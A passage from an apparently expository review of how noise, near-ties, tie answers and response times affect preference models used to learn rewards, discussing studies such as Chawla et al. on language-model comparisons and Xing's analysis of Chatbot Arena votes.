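| 67.5 and 72.5 m² | 1 | 73% | 73% | 59% | 65% |
| 60 and 80 m² | 4 | 98% | 73% | 52% | 73% |
| 20 and 120 m² | 20 | over 99% | 73% | 50% | 62% |

The four models differ most in how they treat very different options. With a constant scale, the best question offers options that are far apart. Distance-normalised noise divides the better option's lead by a distance between the options, as moderate utility models do. In the confidence-aware model, people choose most reliably when the options are moderately far apart. Nadagouda and colleagues justify this by arguing that people lose "a common ground of comparison" when items differ too much.

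That is plausible, but they assume it without measuring it. Their experiments compare ways of choosing questions, using synthetic data, a simulated robot and one randomly selected person's judgements of text summaries. The new method predicted that person's judgements about as well as a search through all the available pairs, and took less time. These results support the faster search but provide little evidence about whether people's confidence follows the assumed curve.

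### Coin flips and several orderings

Language models can also make choices, for example when developers use them to judge other models' answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven openly available models to compare 50 items in pairs on each of four subjects: jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested every pair with four wordings and in both orders.

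The models sometimes declined to choose or reported picking at random. Chawla and colleagues therefore added a coin-flip share a to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(1 over 2) = a/2 + (1 − a) / [1 + exp(−(r(1) − r(2)))]

A coin-flip share and a low scale predict different choice probabilities. If the coin-flip share a is 0.2, the better option gets 68% at a lead of 1, 86% at a lead of 3, and never more than 90%. A logit with a scale of 0.77 also gives 68% at a lead of 1, but it gives 91% at a lead of 3 and approaches 100% as the lead grows. The coin-flip share is also the same for easy and hard pairs, although Chawla and colleagues say that random picks are most common in difficult ethical questions.

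Their main proposal is that each model's answers mix several consistent orderings of the items. The formula applies within each ordering, with its own coin-flip share. They first tested strong stochastic transitivity, which every simply scalable model must satisfy, and rejected it for nearly all combinations of model and subject. They still rejected it when they looked at one wording and one order at a time. The mixture usually predicted answers on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

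All the answers come from the same model, which avoids one problem of pooled human choices. But a single ordering with some hard comparisons also violates strong stochastic transitivity, as in the example with flats A, D and B. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated between comparisons. They did not fit a model whose scale depends on the pair, so variable difficulty may explain the data at least as well as several orderings do.

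The factual subjects illustrate how hard it is to tell confusion from differences in taste. One model ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main ordering. Denver's true position is nineteenth in the United States. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it can't be a difference in taste. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, they estimated three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored sparing children and pregnant women, while the second, with 26%, favored sparing doctors and executives. Those answers came from many people, so the split could easily reflect different tastes.

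### "About equal"

Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "about equal" instead of forcing a choice. A simple way to add this answer to the logit is to assume that people give it whenever the lead they perceive, error included, is smaller than a threshold t. If L is the true lead and G(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), then

P(about equal) = G(μ(L + t)) − G(μ(L − t))

An "about equal" answer gives information that a forced choice does not. At an exact tie with a threshold of t = 1, for example, 46% of people say "about equal" at a scale of 1 and only 24% at a scale of 0.5. Researchers could therefore estimate the scale at a tie, provided the threshold is the same in every question.

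Tie answers might also separate close pairs from pairs whose differences are hard to see. Suppose one pair has a lead of 0.5 and a scale of 1, and another has a lead of 2 and a scale of 0.25. In a forced choice, 62% of annotators pick the better option in each pair. With t = 1, 44% call the first pair about equal, but only 12% say so of the second. Tie answers separate the two pairs in this way if low attention adds error. If low attention instead makes the difference look smaller, annotators perceive the same lead in both pairs and say "about equal" equally often.

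Other researchers ask users how much better one option is than the other. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compared these graded answers with comparisons that allow "about equal", using simulated users in a driving task. Graded answers produced better inferred rewards on two measures, at both low and high noise. On a third measure, the advantage almost vanished when the noise was high. The simulated noise did not depend on the question, so the comparison does not show which format works better when near-ties make answers noisier.

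### Response times

Xing suggests recording how long annotators take. The evidence comes from a perception experiment by Tavares and co-authors, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. Responses averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

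Xing measured information in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more than the choice but still so little that a developer would have to average many response times to learn much about one pair.

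Xing concludes that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that annotators failed to see. The experiment does not establish this, because it varied the size of a visible gap and included no large gaps that were hard to see. An annotator who misses a subtle factual error may take as long as someone comparing two equally good answers, or may choose quickly because one answer looks more polished. Testing the idea would require planting errors that are hard to find and comparing the response times with those for true ties.

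In the same data, the scale ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across the 25 participants, so a given gap was six times as clear to some as to others. As with the survey response times, a developer would have to compare each annotator's times with that annotator's own average.

### How people judge nearly equal outputs

There is little direct evidence about agreement on close pairs. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) asked eight participants to rate recordings of a simulated agent. They often gave different ratings to recordings with similar task scores, which a simulated rater would not do. The rewards learned from their ratings still worked almost as well as those learned from simulated ratings. The inconsistency may not all be noise, because participants could have cared about something the task score leaves out, such as smooth movement.

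*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated near-ties by replacing the true choice probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. The researchers found that the learned reward got worse as they changed more comparisons, and they suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous ones.

Their simulation makes pairs ambiguous regardless of how far apart the true rewards are, so it describes hidden differences better than real near-ties. Pukdee and colleagues simulated real near-ties by comparing a set of rewards with a version that kept the same ranking but spaced the rewards evenly, so that no two were very close. The evenly spaced rewards were easier to learn from few comparisons, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. More data therefore reduces the problem caused by real near-ties, but does not remove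 the bias from a changed rule or a varying scale.

Filtering also discards the questions that show how people trade one quality against another. Without the close pair, the developer in the accuracy and clarity example has only pairs in which one answer is better in one respect and equal in the other. If 98% answer each pair correctly, the estimated weights are both 3.9, and clarity looks as important as accuracy.

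### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The largest test on people's comparisons of AI outputs uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Xing analysed 57,477 comparisons between 64 models, and users called 31% of them a tie. Xing excluded the ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

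If each model had a single score, the log odds would add up around every loop of models, as they do for the three pairs in the accuracy and clarity example. In the real data, 4.2% of the variation in the log odds broke this rule. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The probability of a result this extreme under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.008. This probability rose to 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models.

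The votes are therefore inconsistent with a single score, but the misfit is small. After a rough correction for chance, the best single score loses about 0.0013 bits per vote. The cause is unclear. The votes on each pair of models come from many users and many requests, so the loops could come from differences in taste or from one model being better at programming and another at poetry. Xing acknowledges that the result is consistent with limited attention but could have other explanations.

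None of these studies estimates how the scale of people's comparisons of AI outputs changes with a measure of difficulty, as DeShazo and Fermo did for survey questions. A published test of this kind may exist but is hard to find. Enke and Shubatt's method would suit such a test, because some AI outputs have known errors. Researchers could measure how often annotators miss the errors in different kinds of pairs, predict the scale from features such as length or the number of claims to check, and see whether the predicted scale improves predictions for ordinary comparisons. They would need each annotator to judge the same pair several times to separate differences in taste from noise.
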